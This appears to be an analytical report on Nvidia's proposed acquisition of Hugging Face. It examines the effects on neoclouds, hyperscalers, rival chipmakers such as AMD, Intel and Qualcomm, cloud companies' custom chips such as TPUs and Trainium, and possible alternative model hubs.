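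Nvidia's cloud and data-centre lease commitments came to $102 billion in November, including the $32 billion with neoclouds. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* reported a much larger figure in October. The $32 billion is the fairer figure for testing the "release valve" argument because it excludes capacity that Nvidia wants for itself or has set aside for OpenAI.

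Even that sum is far too large for Hugging Face to absorb. If Nvidia spread the $32 billion evenly over 15 years, it would be about $2.1 billion a year, or 14 times Hugging Face's current revenue. Over five years, it would be $6.4 billion a year, or 43 times current revenue. Much of Hugging Face's revenue also comes from customers who pay for private storage and other services and don't need a GPU.

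However, Nvidia has to fill only the machines that the neoclouds fail to rent out. If 5% of the $2.1 billion went unused, the gap would be about $107 million a year, which Hugging Face might be able to fill if its hosting business grew quickly. It could not make up for a general fall in demand, when its own customers would probably be renting less too.

There is currently no spare chip capacity to release. Kress said in August that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud the company serves, and that she expected supply to remain short at least until Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028. The argument becomes relevant only once the shortage ends.

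If a surplus did appear, Nvidia would already have paid for the idle machines, so renting them out at almost any price would be better than leaving them unused. It could offer them to Hugging Face's users at rates that Amazon or Google could not match without losing money. Patience's view that this would avoid direct competition with the hyperscalers seems doubtful in that case, because customers could choose between a cheap endpoint on Hugging Face and a more expensive one on SageMaker.

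### Why the hyperscalers might gain

Hyperscalers sell the computing that people need to use open-weight models. Dai, who warned in ITPro that the deal would put pressure on hyperscalers, also said that wider use of open models would increase demand for AI infrastructure in general. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) similarly says that Microsoft can earn money from many models because customers run them on its cloud.

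Patience's employer, Futurum, found some support for this in October. Its data show that businesses are using open-weight models for routine tasks, and that most of the gains are going to the companies that sell the infrastructure that runs them.

Open-weight models are also much cheaper to use, which makes the overall effect on the hyperscalers harder to judge. Vercel runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many different models. In August, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens but received only 14% of the estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. Spending per token was therefore

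(14 ÷ 56) ÷ (86 ÷ 44) ≈ 0.13,

or about an eighth of the figure for closed models. Customers who moved all their work from closed models to open ones at these average prices would have to use nearly eight times as many tokens before they spent as much as before. (The averages may exaggerate the saving, because people tend to keep the hardest work for closed models.)

A cloud company could still come out ahead if spending did not recover completely, though. When a customer uses a closed model, part of the bill goes to the laboratory that made it, whereas with an open-weight model the company running the machines can usually keep nearly all of it. The cloud company would get a bigger share of a smaller bill. Whether that left it better off would depend on how much of its business came from selling closed models or renting machines to the laboratories that make them.

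The deal may have little to do with the adoption of open-weight models. Businesses were adopting them before Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face and would presumably continue if regulators blocked the purchase. The hyperscalers would benefit from Nvidia's ownership only if it led to better models or made them easier to use, for example because Nvidia spent more on the Hub than an independent Hugging Face could afford.

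The shortage of chips also protects the hyperscalers for now. If Hugging Face sends a customer to a neocloud instead of Amazon, Amazon can rent the same GPU to the next customer in the queue. It loses the customer relationship, which may matter later, but very little revenue. Cloud companies would lose more revenue from this steering if they had idle machines.

### What smaller clouds could gain

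Nvidia has good reason to want the smaller clouds, or neoclouds, to grow. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimated that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Several of them are developing their own chips, while neoclouds generally are not. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

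In the quarter Nvidia reported in November, customers other than hyperscalers bought $47.5 billion of data-centre products, nearly three times as much as a year before. But their share of data-centre sales slipped from 45.3% to 44.1%, and Kress said Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in its support. Tunguz argued that tighter financing would slow the neoclouds and give bargaining power back to the hyperscalers.

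Hugging Face could give Nvidia a cheaper way to help neoclouds. A guarantee may cost Nvidia billions if customers don't appear, whereas adding a neocloud to the Inference Endpoints menu would cost almost nothing. Neoclouds could use the publicity, since few are as well known to ordinary businesses as Amazon or Microsoft. Where Nvidia shares a neocloud's revenue, it would also earn something from each extra customer once the neocloud had passed the guaranteed minimum. Nvidia would then prefer that customer to choose the neocloud over a hyperscaler, even if both used identical Nvidia GPUs.

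Demand for this kind of hosting may also grow. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune that he was already seeing a change in how enterprises approach open-source models. Smaller providers such as Together, Baseten and Fireworks compete to run those models. A good position on Hugging Face could help a young company among them substantially, but it would matter little to CoreWeave or Nebius, which fill whole data centres through contracts with a few very large customers. Some of those customers are hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds when they run out of capacity.

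The smaller clouds would also become more dependent on Nvidia. It already supplies their chips and guarantees some of their debts, and after the deal it would control Hugging Face, where they find some of their customers. If Nvidia later had idle capacity of its own, it could undercut their prices there. Amazon and Google could respond by shifting more work to their own chips, but a neocloud that rents out only Nvidia's GPUs has no such alternative.

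## What would it change for AMD, Intel and other rival chipmakers?

Dai's warning in ITPro also covered "alternative hardware players", the companies whose chips compete with Nvidia's. They depend on Hugging Face mainly for its free software libraries, which help models run on chips from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. If a bank's model crashes on an AMD GPU, or runs at half the speed it should, the bank will probably rent an Nvidia GPU even if AMD's costs less. After the deal, the Hugging Face engineers who maintain these libraries would work for Nvidia.

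### The libraries that chipmakers need

To run the weights it downloads, the bank needs code that specifies which calculations to do with them, and in what order. The Transformers library supplies that code. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) calls it the "source of truth" for model designs. The library contained more than 400 designs in December 2025, and Hugging Face had been adding one to three new models a week for five years.

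Large users rarely run models in Transformers itself. A company with a million letters to process would normally use a serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which gets as many answers as possible out of each chip. Hugging Face doesn't try to match these engines for speed, but has worked with their developers so that the engines can load a model's design straight from Transformers. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, this gives engines and training tools each new model as soon as Hugging Face adds it.

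Most of the chip-specific code is in PyTorch, a free framework that Transformers runs on. PyTorch belongs to an industry foundation, not to Hugging Face, so a chipmaker with a good PyTorch back end can run most of Transformers without asking Hugging Face for anything. In an example from Hugging Face's *AMD + 🤗*, the code for running a model on an AMD GPU is identical to the code for an Nvidia GPU, including the device name, "cuda".

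Where PyTorch alone is not enough, Hugging Face offers Optimum, a family of add-ons for particular chips. Optimum Intel, for example, converts models for OpenVINO, Intel's inference software. Similar add-ons exist for the chips that cloud companies design.

Llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, originally to run a compressed model on a MacBook (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). Llama.cpp does its arithmetic with ggml, a library by the same developers, who joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026) called llama.cpp "the fundamental building block for local inference".

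Unlike Transformers, llama.cpp contains its own back ends. Its documentation lists back ends for AMD, Intel and Qualcomm Adreno GPUs, alongside CUDA for Nvidia's. It lists two more as in progress, for Intel's OpenVINO and for the Hexagon processor in Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. Nvidia would therefore have a more direct say over rivals' support in llama.cpp than in Transformers, though mostly on PCs and phones, where it earns far less than in data centres.

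### How a new model comes to run on an AMD GPU

Suppose a laboratory releases a model with a new design, and the bank wants to run it on AMD's hardware. Several groups have to do some work first:

1. The laboratory and Hugging Face write the model's code for Transformers, sometimes before the public release. Each pays its own engineers. The code is nearly the same for every chip.
2. AMD provides the back end. It pays for the development of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, and for connecting ROCm to PyTorch. Most of this already exists when a new model appears, so AMD has to add code only if the model uses an unfamiliar calculation.
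3. AMD's engineers tune the kernels, the short low-level routines that do the heaviest arithmetic. One AMD team writes a collection of kernels called AITER, and Hugging Face's staff help to put them on the Hub, where Transformers users can load them.
4. Hugging Face runs automatic tests on AMD machines to check that the model still gives the right answers. Its staff write the tests and find machines for them, and AMD has provided early access to new chips.
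5. Hugging Face's maintainers, who decide what goes into the library, review any fixes and accept them or ask for changes. Hugging Face pays the maintainers it employs.

AMD pays for most of the work that is specific to its chips, while Hugging Face employs the people who check it.

Hugging Face (2026) described its testing of the MI455X, a data-centre GPU that AMD introduced in July. Hugging Face got the chip early and ran its tests for 24 important model designs. Some tests failed at first. Engineers from the two companies got Flash Attention, a fast method for one of the heaviest calculations in a language model, to work reliably. They also added support for audio and video and resolved differences in the models' output. About 99.5% of the tests then passed, compared with 99.4% on AMD's older MI300 and 99.1% on Nvidia's A10.

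Those percentages show that models work on the chip, but not how fast they run. Hugging Face promised to provide speed comparisons later. It did measure the benefit of the MI455X's larger memory, which is 432 gigabytes compared with 192 for the MI300. A model that takes up 64 gigabytes leaves 368 gigabytes free on the MI455X and 128 on the MI300, and the MI455X could handle more than three times as many requests at once.

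### Where a rival could lose time

Huang promised that Nvidia's hardware "will not be required" to use Hugging Face, as DW reported. AMD could fall behind without any such requirement.

The first change might be that AMD stops giving Hugging Face early access to new chips. Hugging Face published its MI455X results on the day AMD introduced the chip, which was possible only because AMD had let Hugging Face's engineers use the hardware beforehand. To continue this after the deal, AMD would have to show unreleased chips to employees of its strongest competitor. Nvidia could promise to keep those employees apart from its chip designers, but AMD might still prefer to wait until launch day. AMD's customers would then get working software later, even if Hugging Face's engineers did their jobs well.

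A lack of tests on AMD machines would hurt AMD more than a delay to the model's code, since Nvidia's customers need the same code. Programmers change Transformers constantly, and a change that works on an Nvidia GPU can break something on AMD's. Without a test on an AMD machine, Hugging Face may not find out until a user complains.

Gaps like this already occur. In 2026 a developer posting as kashif proposed automatic AMD tests for TRL, a Hugging Face library for training models further. AMD had asked Hugging Face to support TRL, but a reviewer pointed out that the tests could not run until someone allocated an AMD machine. Hugging Face also stopped building Flash Attention for AMD's MI355 in one of its test set-ups because the extra build took too long, according to a note in the code. It kept building it for the MI300 and MI325.

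Neither decision looks hostile, and Hugging Face made both before Nvidia owned it. But after the deal, Nvidia could leave more of these gaps open and give equally ordinary reasons. Outsiders would find it hard to tell deliberate neglect from a shortage of staff or machines.

Slow reviews of AMD's fixes would have a similar effect. If each review took two weeks longer and every new model needed a fix, between two and six recent models would be waiting at any time. The real number would be lower because many models need no special fix. But the delay would come at a bad time, since interest in an open-weight model is often greatest in the weeks after its release.

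Hugging Face could also optimise its software for Nvidia's chips first. From version 5, Transformers can automatically use specialised kernels where the user's hardware and software allow it. If Hugging Face prepared Nvidia's kernels in the first week and AMD's in the sixth, AMD's customers would use slower general-purpose routines for five weeks, and some would blame AMD's chips for the slower performance.

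Software tuning can greatly increase a chip's output. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a continuing set of inference benchmarks called InferenceX. Its *InferenceX Research* reports that the peak output of AMD's MI355X on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rose from about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU in February 2026 to 6,400 in May, because of three updates to AMD's kernels and a change in how many GPUs shared the model. At those rates, a customer who needed a million tokens per second would have had to rent about 770 GPUs in February but only 156 in May. Hugging Face probably could not have delayed these improvements, because they came from AMD's own kernels and how a serving engine was set up.

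### What AMD, Intel and Qualcomm have on the platform

AMD has the closest working relationship with Hugging Face of the three. By May 2024, Hugging Face was regularly running tens of thousands of small tests on AMD's MI250 and MI300 GPUs. It now tests Transformers on the MI300 every day and plans to add the MI455X. It is also extending the tests to AMD's PC chips. *Transformers CI on AMD Strix Halo* gives results for 473 model designs on one such chip, the Ryzen AI Max+ 395.

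AMD also publishes on the Hub. In September 2025, its account had 282 team members and offered four datasets, a video-generation model and compressed versions of other companies' models, including a version of Meta's Llama 2 prepared for a standard industry benchmark.

Intel and Qualcomm rely more on the add-ons and on llama.cpp. Optimum lets models from the Hub run in Intel's own inference software. Qualcomm's back ends matter mainly for phones and laptops. eWeek noted that Hugging Face's documentation covers AMD's GPUs and the cloud companies' chips as well as Nvidia's, and saw no indication that Nvidia planned to restrict this support.

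None of the three chipmakers seems to have publicly objected to the deal. As Hugging Face shareholders, they stand to be paid when it closes. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, defended open-source AI on 23 July (Herrera, 2026, *AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*), but that was a month before news of the deal broke.

In late September, AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion in shares for World Labs, an AI company led by Fei-Fei Li, who will become AMD's chief scientist. *AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal is a direct answer* (TweakTown, 2026) presented the deal as a response to Nvidia, which seems exaggerated because World Labs develops models of three-dimensional space and does not run a model-sharing site. AMD wants World Labs' expertise to help shape future chips and systems, according to *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Downing,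 2026).

In response, the llama.cpp team promised to keep the project independent of any one chip and to continue developing every back end. It also said that Nvidia's engineers had been contributing code and providing test machines for more than a year. This useful work had therefore already earned Nvidia some influence over llama.cpp.

### How AMD's chips compare on open-weight models

Tests of AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's B200 show how much a GPU's speed depends on software. In the table below, a figure above 1 means AMD's GPU produced more tokens in the same time. The figures come from Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*.

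| Model | MI355X output relative to B200 | Tester and date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | Signal65, August 2026 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.27 | Signal65, August 2026 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.86 | Signal65, August 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.53 | SemiAnalysis, July 2026 |

The two testers used different methods, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Signal65's figures are medians, and the individual results varied widely. AMD's GPU was usually slower on Kimi-K2.6, but its larger memory let it produce up to 1.96 times as much when handling many long requests at once. For GPT-OSS-120B, Signal65 also used different serving software on each chip. SemiAnalysis also says that it compares complete systems, including software.

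AMD has reported closer results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. According to StorageReview, AMD's MI355X ran Llama 2 70B at 92% to 104% of the speed of Nvidia's newer B300, depending on the type of test. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so both companies have had years to tune their software for it. A bank choosing a model in late 2026 would care more about newer models, which AMD has had less time to tune its software for.

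The ranking can also change quickly. In August, AMD's GPU matched the B200 for performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro in a test that replayed real coding sessions by AI agents. AMD's team had worked on SGLang, while the Nvidia results came from vLLM. New work on vLLM then changed the ranking within a week, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. A few weeks' head start in tuning could decide which chip looks better when customers are choosing hardware for a new model.

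### What limits the harm

The testers produced the results in the table with vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and AMD's ATOM, none of which Hugging Face owns. Large customers also use software of this kind, so AMD can do much of its most valuable tuning without a Hugging Face maintainer's approval.

AMD's engineers help run the tests in vLLM. In May 2026, the project accepted a change from AMD's ROCm team that reorganised the tests on AMD machines as new MI300s became available (Karatzas, 2026, *Refine gating tests*). The change removed several AMD tests during the transition, so AMD's coverage can have gaps even where its own staff do the work.

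If Hugging Face neglects AMD, AMD could also maintain its own versions of Transformers, Optimum and llama.cpp, which are all open source. Keeping them up to date would take continual work, but AMD can afford the engineers. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az AMD és az Intel közösen fejleszti az AI-t* (2026), a Hungarian report on AMD's work with Intel, links to news that AMD's market value had reached $1 trillion in September.

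That work with Intel is an example of chipmakers improving shared software outside Hugging Face. *AMD And Intel Unite To Supercharge AI Software Across All x86 CPUs* (Killian, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in October to pool their code for speeding up PyTorch on x86 processors, the main type of CPU in PCs and servers. PyTorch will use a single library, oneDNN, by default, and AMD will add its own optimisations to it. This should help people who run models on CPUs, including Transformers users, but it doesn't improve the software for AMD's data-centre GPUs.

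AMD's worst software problems had little to do with Hugging Face and would have persisted even if Hugging Face were completely neutral. In a 2025 review of those problems, SemiAnalysis found that AMD had less than a twentieth as many GPUs as Nvidia and urged it to invest in more. It also judged that AMD was falling further behind on the software that lets many GPUs work together.

The deal would therefore probably hurt AMD most among people who use Transformers or llama.cpp directly, such as researchers, small companies and PC owners. They can't easily write their own kernels, and many would give up on a chip if they couldn't get it working within a few hours. They buy few data-centre GPUs, so AMD would lose little revenue at first. It would lose more later if fewer programmers learned to use its chips and recommended them to employers.

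### Qualcomm's purchase of Modular

Qualcomm, best known for its phone chips, had already started investing in software that works across different companies' hardware. On 24 June 2026, ten weeks before Nvidia announced its deal, Qualcomm agreed to buy Modular. Qualcomm (2026) says Modular's software lets developers run models on CPUs, GPUs and custom chips without rewriting the code for each one.

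Qualcomm's purchase of Modular was worth $3.92 billion, according to Quartz (2026), or about 30% of the price of Hugging Face. Qualcomm paid entirely in shares, issuing up to 19.2 million of them, a figure Manufacturing Dive also found in the securities filing. Qualcomm completed the purchase on 29 July and made Modular's co-founder Chris Lattner executive vice-president for advanced AI software.

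If Modular's approach works, a new chip will need much less hand-tuning before it can run popular models well. That would especially help Qualcomm, which planned to start shipping AI processors for data centres before the end of 2026 and cannot expect thousands of outside programmers to write kernels for an unfamiliar product. AMD and Intel could benefit too, as long as Qualcomm keeps supporting their chips.

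Qualcomm has promised, in terms much like Nvidia's, that Modular will remain open and continue to work across different kinds of hardware. Its promise is easier to believe than Nvidia's, because Qualcomm has barely begun to sell AI chips for data centres, and few data-centre developers would adopt software that ran well only on those chips. Nvidia's chips are so common that software tuned mainly for them would still suit most users.

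Modular competes with only part of what Nvidia is buying. Its software could make rival chipmakers less dependent on CUDA and on Hugging Face's help with kernels. But its users would still need somewhere to find and download models, and for open-weight models that is usually the Hub.

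## What would it change for the chips that cloud companies design themselves?

AMD has to persuade other companies to buy its chips, but Google can use its TPUs for its own work, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips partly or mainly for their own use. A custom chip can therefore succeed without gaining any customers through Hugging Face. The deal matters more for chips that depend on outside customers.

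### Who uses custom chips

Google has been designing Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for more than a decade, and vLLM supports generations up to the v7x, also called Ironwood. Amazon designs Trainium, whose third generation went on sale in December 2025, and Inferentia, an older line for inference only. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026, mainly to run models for its own services and for OpenAI. Meta uses its MTIA chips largely to choose which posts and adverts people see.

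Much of the computing work done on these chips comes from the companies that designed them. Google's *TorchTPU* lists the Gemini models and the video generator Veo among the systems that Google trains and runs on TPUs. Google doesn't get Gemini from the Hub, so Hugging Face's rankings and defaults couldn't move it to Nvidia GPUs.

Large AI laboratories provide much of the rest, through contracts they negotiate directly. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The same month, Amazon opened a group of data centres for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Anthropic keeps its weights private and employs specialists who write code for each chip, so it hardly needs Hugging Face for this work either. Google has also begun selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centres, starting with Meta's, according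 to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta publishes models on the Hub but does not need the Hub to run them.

That leaves outside customers who want to run open-weight models, such as the bank with its letters. They usually find their models on the Hub, and they need software that makes those models work on an unfamiliar chip. After the deal, Nvidia could influence both the Hub and that software.

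The size of this business is hard to estimate. A total for TPUs would combine Gemini, Anthropic's models and everything else, so even an accurate count would not show how many chips run models from the Hub. Customer numbers are not much more useful. Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026) reports that more than 30 customers had early access to Amazon's new Trainium software. 최's *AWS, 파이토치 AI 코드 그대로 돌린다⋯'토치뉴런' 공개* (2026) lists among them the speech company Cartesia and the Lieber Institute, which studies brain development. Cartesia builds its own models, so its interest in Trainium is weak evidence about demand from people who download other companies' models.

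Hugging Face's revenue puts an upper limit on TPU rentals through its Inference Endpoints, a small part of the TPU business. The cheapest TPU offered there, the v5e, costs $1.20 an hour, or about $10,500 a year if it runs all the time. If all of Hugging Face's $150 million in annual revenue came from renting out these chips, it would pay for about 14,000 of them, compared with the million TPUs that Anthropic may use. The true number must be far lower. But this limit doesn't apply to the whole business, because it leaves out customers who download a model and rent TPUs directly from Google, who are probably a much larger group.

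### Running a model from the Hub on a TPU

Suppose the bank has chosen one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Google offers it a good price on TPUs. Until January 2026, its engineers might have started with Optimum-TPU, a library that Hugging Face wrote to connect Transformers to Google's chips. But the library covered only some versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral's models, so it did not cover Qwen. Hugging Face has since stopped developing it, and the project's page, *Optimum-TPU*, now directs anyone who wants inference to a different program, tpu-inference.

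Hugging Face does not maintain tpu-inference, a plug-in for vLLM. According to the vLLM project, a small team of Google employees and core vLLM contributors began work on the current TPU software in February 2025. Customers can also skip the installation, because Google Cloud's own catalogue, Model Garden, offers one-click deployment on TPUs for several models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and Nvidia could not remove that option.

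Model coverage is still uneven. vLLM's *Recommended Model and Feature Matrices* marks each tested model as passing or failing, and notes that developers are still adding features that large, complex models need to run well, including support for MLA, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek's models use. The bank might do better with SGLang, which, according to LMSYS (2026), already runs Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other model families on recent TPUs.

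SGLang's existing TPU version uses JAX, Google's own framework, but most developers write their models for PyTorch, so someone has to rebuild each new design in JAX before it will run. Google tried to avoid this kind of work in 2020 with a version of PyTorch for TPUs, but developers had to edit their models' code and then wait a long time while the software translated it for the chip. "Getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult," Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, told The Stack.

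Google and Meta released a replacement, TorchTPU, on 20 October 2026. It makes a TPU look like an ordinary PyTorch device, so in the simplest case a developer changes "cuda" to "tpu" and runs the same code. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the developers checked it on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Those are fewer than 0.2% of the models on the Hub, but they probably account for most downloads.

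The check showed that the models run, but not that they run fast. Simpson warns that changing one word will not give peak speed, because developers often design their models to suit GPUs. Engineers still have to write the most demanding routines specifically for TPUs. But in *TorchTPU*, SemiAnalysis expects the new software to make it cheaper to add models and to bring TPUs closer to supporting them on the day of release, as Nvidia's chips do. SemiAnalysis has already used the software to test Ironwood on Qwen3.5 397B.

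Hugging Face still does some work to support Google's chips. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Google worked with Hugging Face, Meta and the developers of vLLM and SGLang to make their software compatible with TorchTPU. After the deal, Google would be asking Nvidia's employees for this help, and would face the same dilemma as AMD over whether to show them unreleased chips.

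### Running one on Trainium

Hugging Face has done more of the software work for Amazon's chips. Its Optimum Neuron library was the standard way to run models from the Hub on Trainium and Inferentia. Because Amazon's older software could not run ordinary PyTorch code step by step, Hugging Face maintained separate versions of its model and training code so that users did not have to work around this themselves.

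One difficulty is compiling a model, which means translating it into instructions for a particular chip. AWS estimates that this can take an hour or more the first time a user starts Llama 4 on Trainium. Hugging Face stores compiled versions of popular models so that customers can skip the wait. Hugging Face's *AWS Neuron optimum model cache* describes an "AWS Inferentia & Trainium" tab in the "Deploy" menu, where customers can copy the code to deploy one of these versions on SageMaker. But Hugging Face stores only some configurations of each model. Customers who want a different one must compile it themselves beforehand, according to Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation*.

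After the deal, Nvidia would decide which models to compile for Amazon's chips and how soon. If it stopped adding new ones, the tab would still work, but its models would become increasingly outdated.

Amazon has its own way of running models on its chips, which also uses vLLM. AWS's *AI Inference on Neuron* gives Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as examples of models that are ready for production. Support for newer models is less certain. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, a reply about how to find supported models points to a folder of contributed versions and proposed additions for Qwen3.6 and GLM-5. It warns that the contributed versions vary greatly in performance and accuracy. The bank could tolerate a model that sorts its letters slowly, but one that sends complaints to the mortgage department would do more harm than good.

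Amazon addresses these problems with TorchNeuron, which it released as a public beta the same day Google released TorchTPU. It works much like TorchTPU: the developer replaces "cuda" with "neuron". Transformers and four other Hugging Face libraries now treat Trainium as an ordinary device, and Hugging Face recommends using them directly instead of Optimum Neuron (PyTorchKR, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*, 2026).

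TorchNeuron's faster mode still has to compile the model again whenever it meets an input of a new size. The bank's letters are all different lengths, so its engineers would have to pad the shorter ones with blanks. If they padded every letter to 512 tokens, a 300-token letter would need 212 blanks, and about 41% of the positions the chip processed for that letter would be empty. They could waste less by sorting the letters into several standard lengths, but on an Nvidia GPU they might never have had to think about letter length.

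Getting the best performance from the chip can also take a long time. The speech-recognition company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 only after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026). A large customer may recover the cost of that tuning through lower prices, but a customer with four accelerators probably won't.

TorchNeuron does not support Inferentia2 or first-generation Trainium. Inferentia2 is the Amazon chip that Hugging Face rents out through Inference Endpoints. Inferentia2 users cannot follow Hugging Face's advice to move to the standard libraries, so many of them will still need Optimum Neuron. Nvidia could retire that library after the deal and reasonably say that it was out of date.

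Google and Amazon began taking over this work for their newer chips well before Nvidia's offer. Google started TorchTPU in mid-2025, and AWS says it announced TorchNeuron in December 2025. Both plug into PyTorch, which Hugging Face does not control. Wheatley reported that Amazon has also contributed code to PyTorch that makes several features less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia would therefore have less control over these chips' software than it would have had a year earlier. But it would still employ the people who maintain Transformers, and a careless change to that library could break a model on Trainium, as it could on AMD's GPUs.

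### Open-weight models as a hedge

Nvidia may have bought Hugging Face partly as a hedge against its biggest customers building their own chips, a possibility raised in *The Bigger Bet Behind Nvidia’s $12.9 Billion Hugging Face Deal* (Booth, 2026). Patience makes the argument in more detail, using Anthropic and OpenAI as the main examples.

Both laboratories are investing in custom chips or other alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has put tens of billions of dollars into AI laboratories, which gives it a share of their success but does not oblige them to keep using its chips. If businesses buy nearly all their AI from a few laboratories, and those laboratories move to custom chips, Nvidia loses the work whatever hardware the businesses would have preferred. A business that uses open-weight models chooses its own hardware. *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (Nusca, 2026) notes that this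 usually means Nvidia's GPUs. A good supply of open-weight models would therefore keep many separate customers buying from Nvidia even if the laboratories switched to other chips.

The argument depends on users of open-weight models relying more on Nvidia's chips than the laboratories behind closed models do. In an example with invented numbers, a business moves work that occupies 100 accelerators from a closed model to an open-weight one. If the closed model's laboratory did 40% of its work on Nvidia's chips, compared with 90% for users of open-weight models, Nvidia's part of the business's work would rise from 40 accelerators to 90.

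Nvidia's gain depends on the gap between those two percentages, which TorchTPU and TorchNeuron could narrow. If they helped custom chips reduce Nvidia's share of open-weight work from 90% to 60%, Nvidia would gain only 20 accelerators. At 40%, the same as its share of the laboratories' work, it would gain nothing. The business may also choose a smaller model. If the open-weight model needs only half as many accelerators, Nvidia gets 45 of the 50 at a 90% share, five more than it had before.

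The weakness matters more in the long term than in the next year or two. For now, TPU and Trainium users still have to check lists of supported models and plan around input sizes. But the software for these chips improved a great deal in 2026, and the hedge is meant to protect Nvidia in a future when custom chips are more common. By then they will probably also be easier to use.

It is also unclear why Nvidia needs to own Hugging Face for the hedge to work. It could pay for more open models, as it already does with Nemotron, and leave the Hub independent. Patience argues that ownership would make Nvidia less dependent on another company to maintain a healthy supply of open models. That is a fair point, since Hugging Face doesn't yet make a profit, but several other companies wanted to buy it and would presumably have kept it running.

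If the hedge works, it could affect custom chips that have nothing to do with the Hub. Anthropic rents TPUs and Trainium chips because people pay to use its models. If enough of them switched to open-weight models, Anthropic would need fewer chips than it expected, and Google and Amazon would have to find other users for them. This could happen even if Nvidia treated everyone fairly on Hugging Face. Patience predicts that the laboratories would respond to this pressure by moving to their own chips faster, which would make Nvidia's original problem worse.

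### Which chips are most exposed

Among the chips that cloud companies design, Amazon's Inferentia2 depends most on Hugging Face, which rents it out and maintains much of the software its users need. But Amazon has already left the chip out of TorchNeuron, so the deal would mostly speed up an existing decline.

Amazon has more to lose with Trainium2 and Trainium3 because it wants outside developers to try them. Those developers are likely to start with Transformers, and Amazon's new software is still in beta. A few bad experiences in the first months could send them back to Nvidia. Google wants the same kind of customer for its TPUs, but it is in a stronger position because it has tested TorchTPU on thousands of popular models, and Meta is both a customer and a partner in writing the software.

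Amazon and Google can also run open-weight models on their own chips without asking customers to do anything. When a developer sends a request to Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon chooses the hardware, and the developer doesn't see which chip is used. Nvidia's control of Hugging Face would make little difference there unless new models reached the Hub in a form that took Amazon much longer to prepare. The risk is mainly to customers who rent a TPU or Trainium machine and set it up themselves.

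Microsoft could use Maia in the same way, behind the services it sells. Its customers mostly don't choose the chip, so they have no reason to look for Maia among the chips Hugging Face offers. Meta's MTIA is the least exposed to the purchase, because Meta's ranking systems would run on it whether or not Hugging Face existed.

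## Could cloud companies and chipmakers move to another platform?

Dai said in ITPro that rivals might respond to the deal by investing more quickly in independent model repositories. Patience advised watching whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft begin steering developers towards other hubs. These three companies could easily afford to build a hub, since Hugging Face nearly covers its costs on revenue that is tiny by their standards, but getting developers to move to it would be harder.

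### What rivals could copy

Google can upload Gemma wherever it likes because it owns the model, but whether a company can upload other people's models depends on their licences. Pirate Face offers copies of Hugging Face's models as torrents, which users' computers pass to one another without a central server. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* features models under two common permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, and counts more than 669,000 eligible models, a little under a quarter of those on the Hub.

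The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence also allows copying. cross (2026), in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, counted 48 groups of models released under it and noted that Nvidia had agreed in May to use it for future Nemotron models. Nvidia would therefore have little basis to object if a rival hub offered those models. Some licences are more restrictive for large companies. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is close to MIT but has an extra clause that applies above $10 billion, which could apply to a hyperscaler.

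A useful copy of the Hub would also be much smaller than the original. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. With 2.96 million models on the Hub in August, that is about 44,000 repositories. If they averaged 50 gigabytes each, they would take up about 2.2 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). For comparison, Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory, announced in August that Hugging Face was expanding the laboratory's storage to nearly two petabytes.

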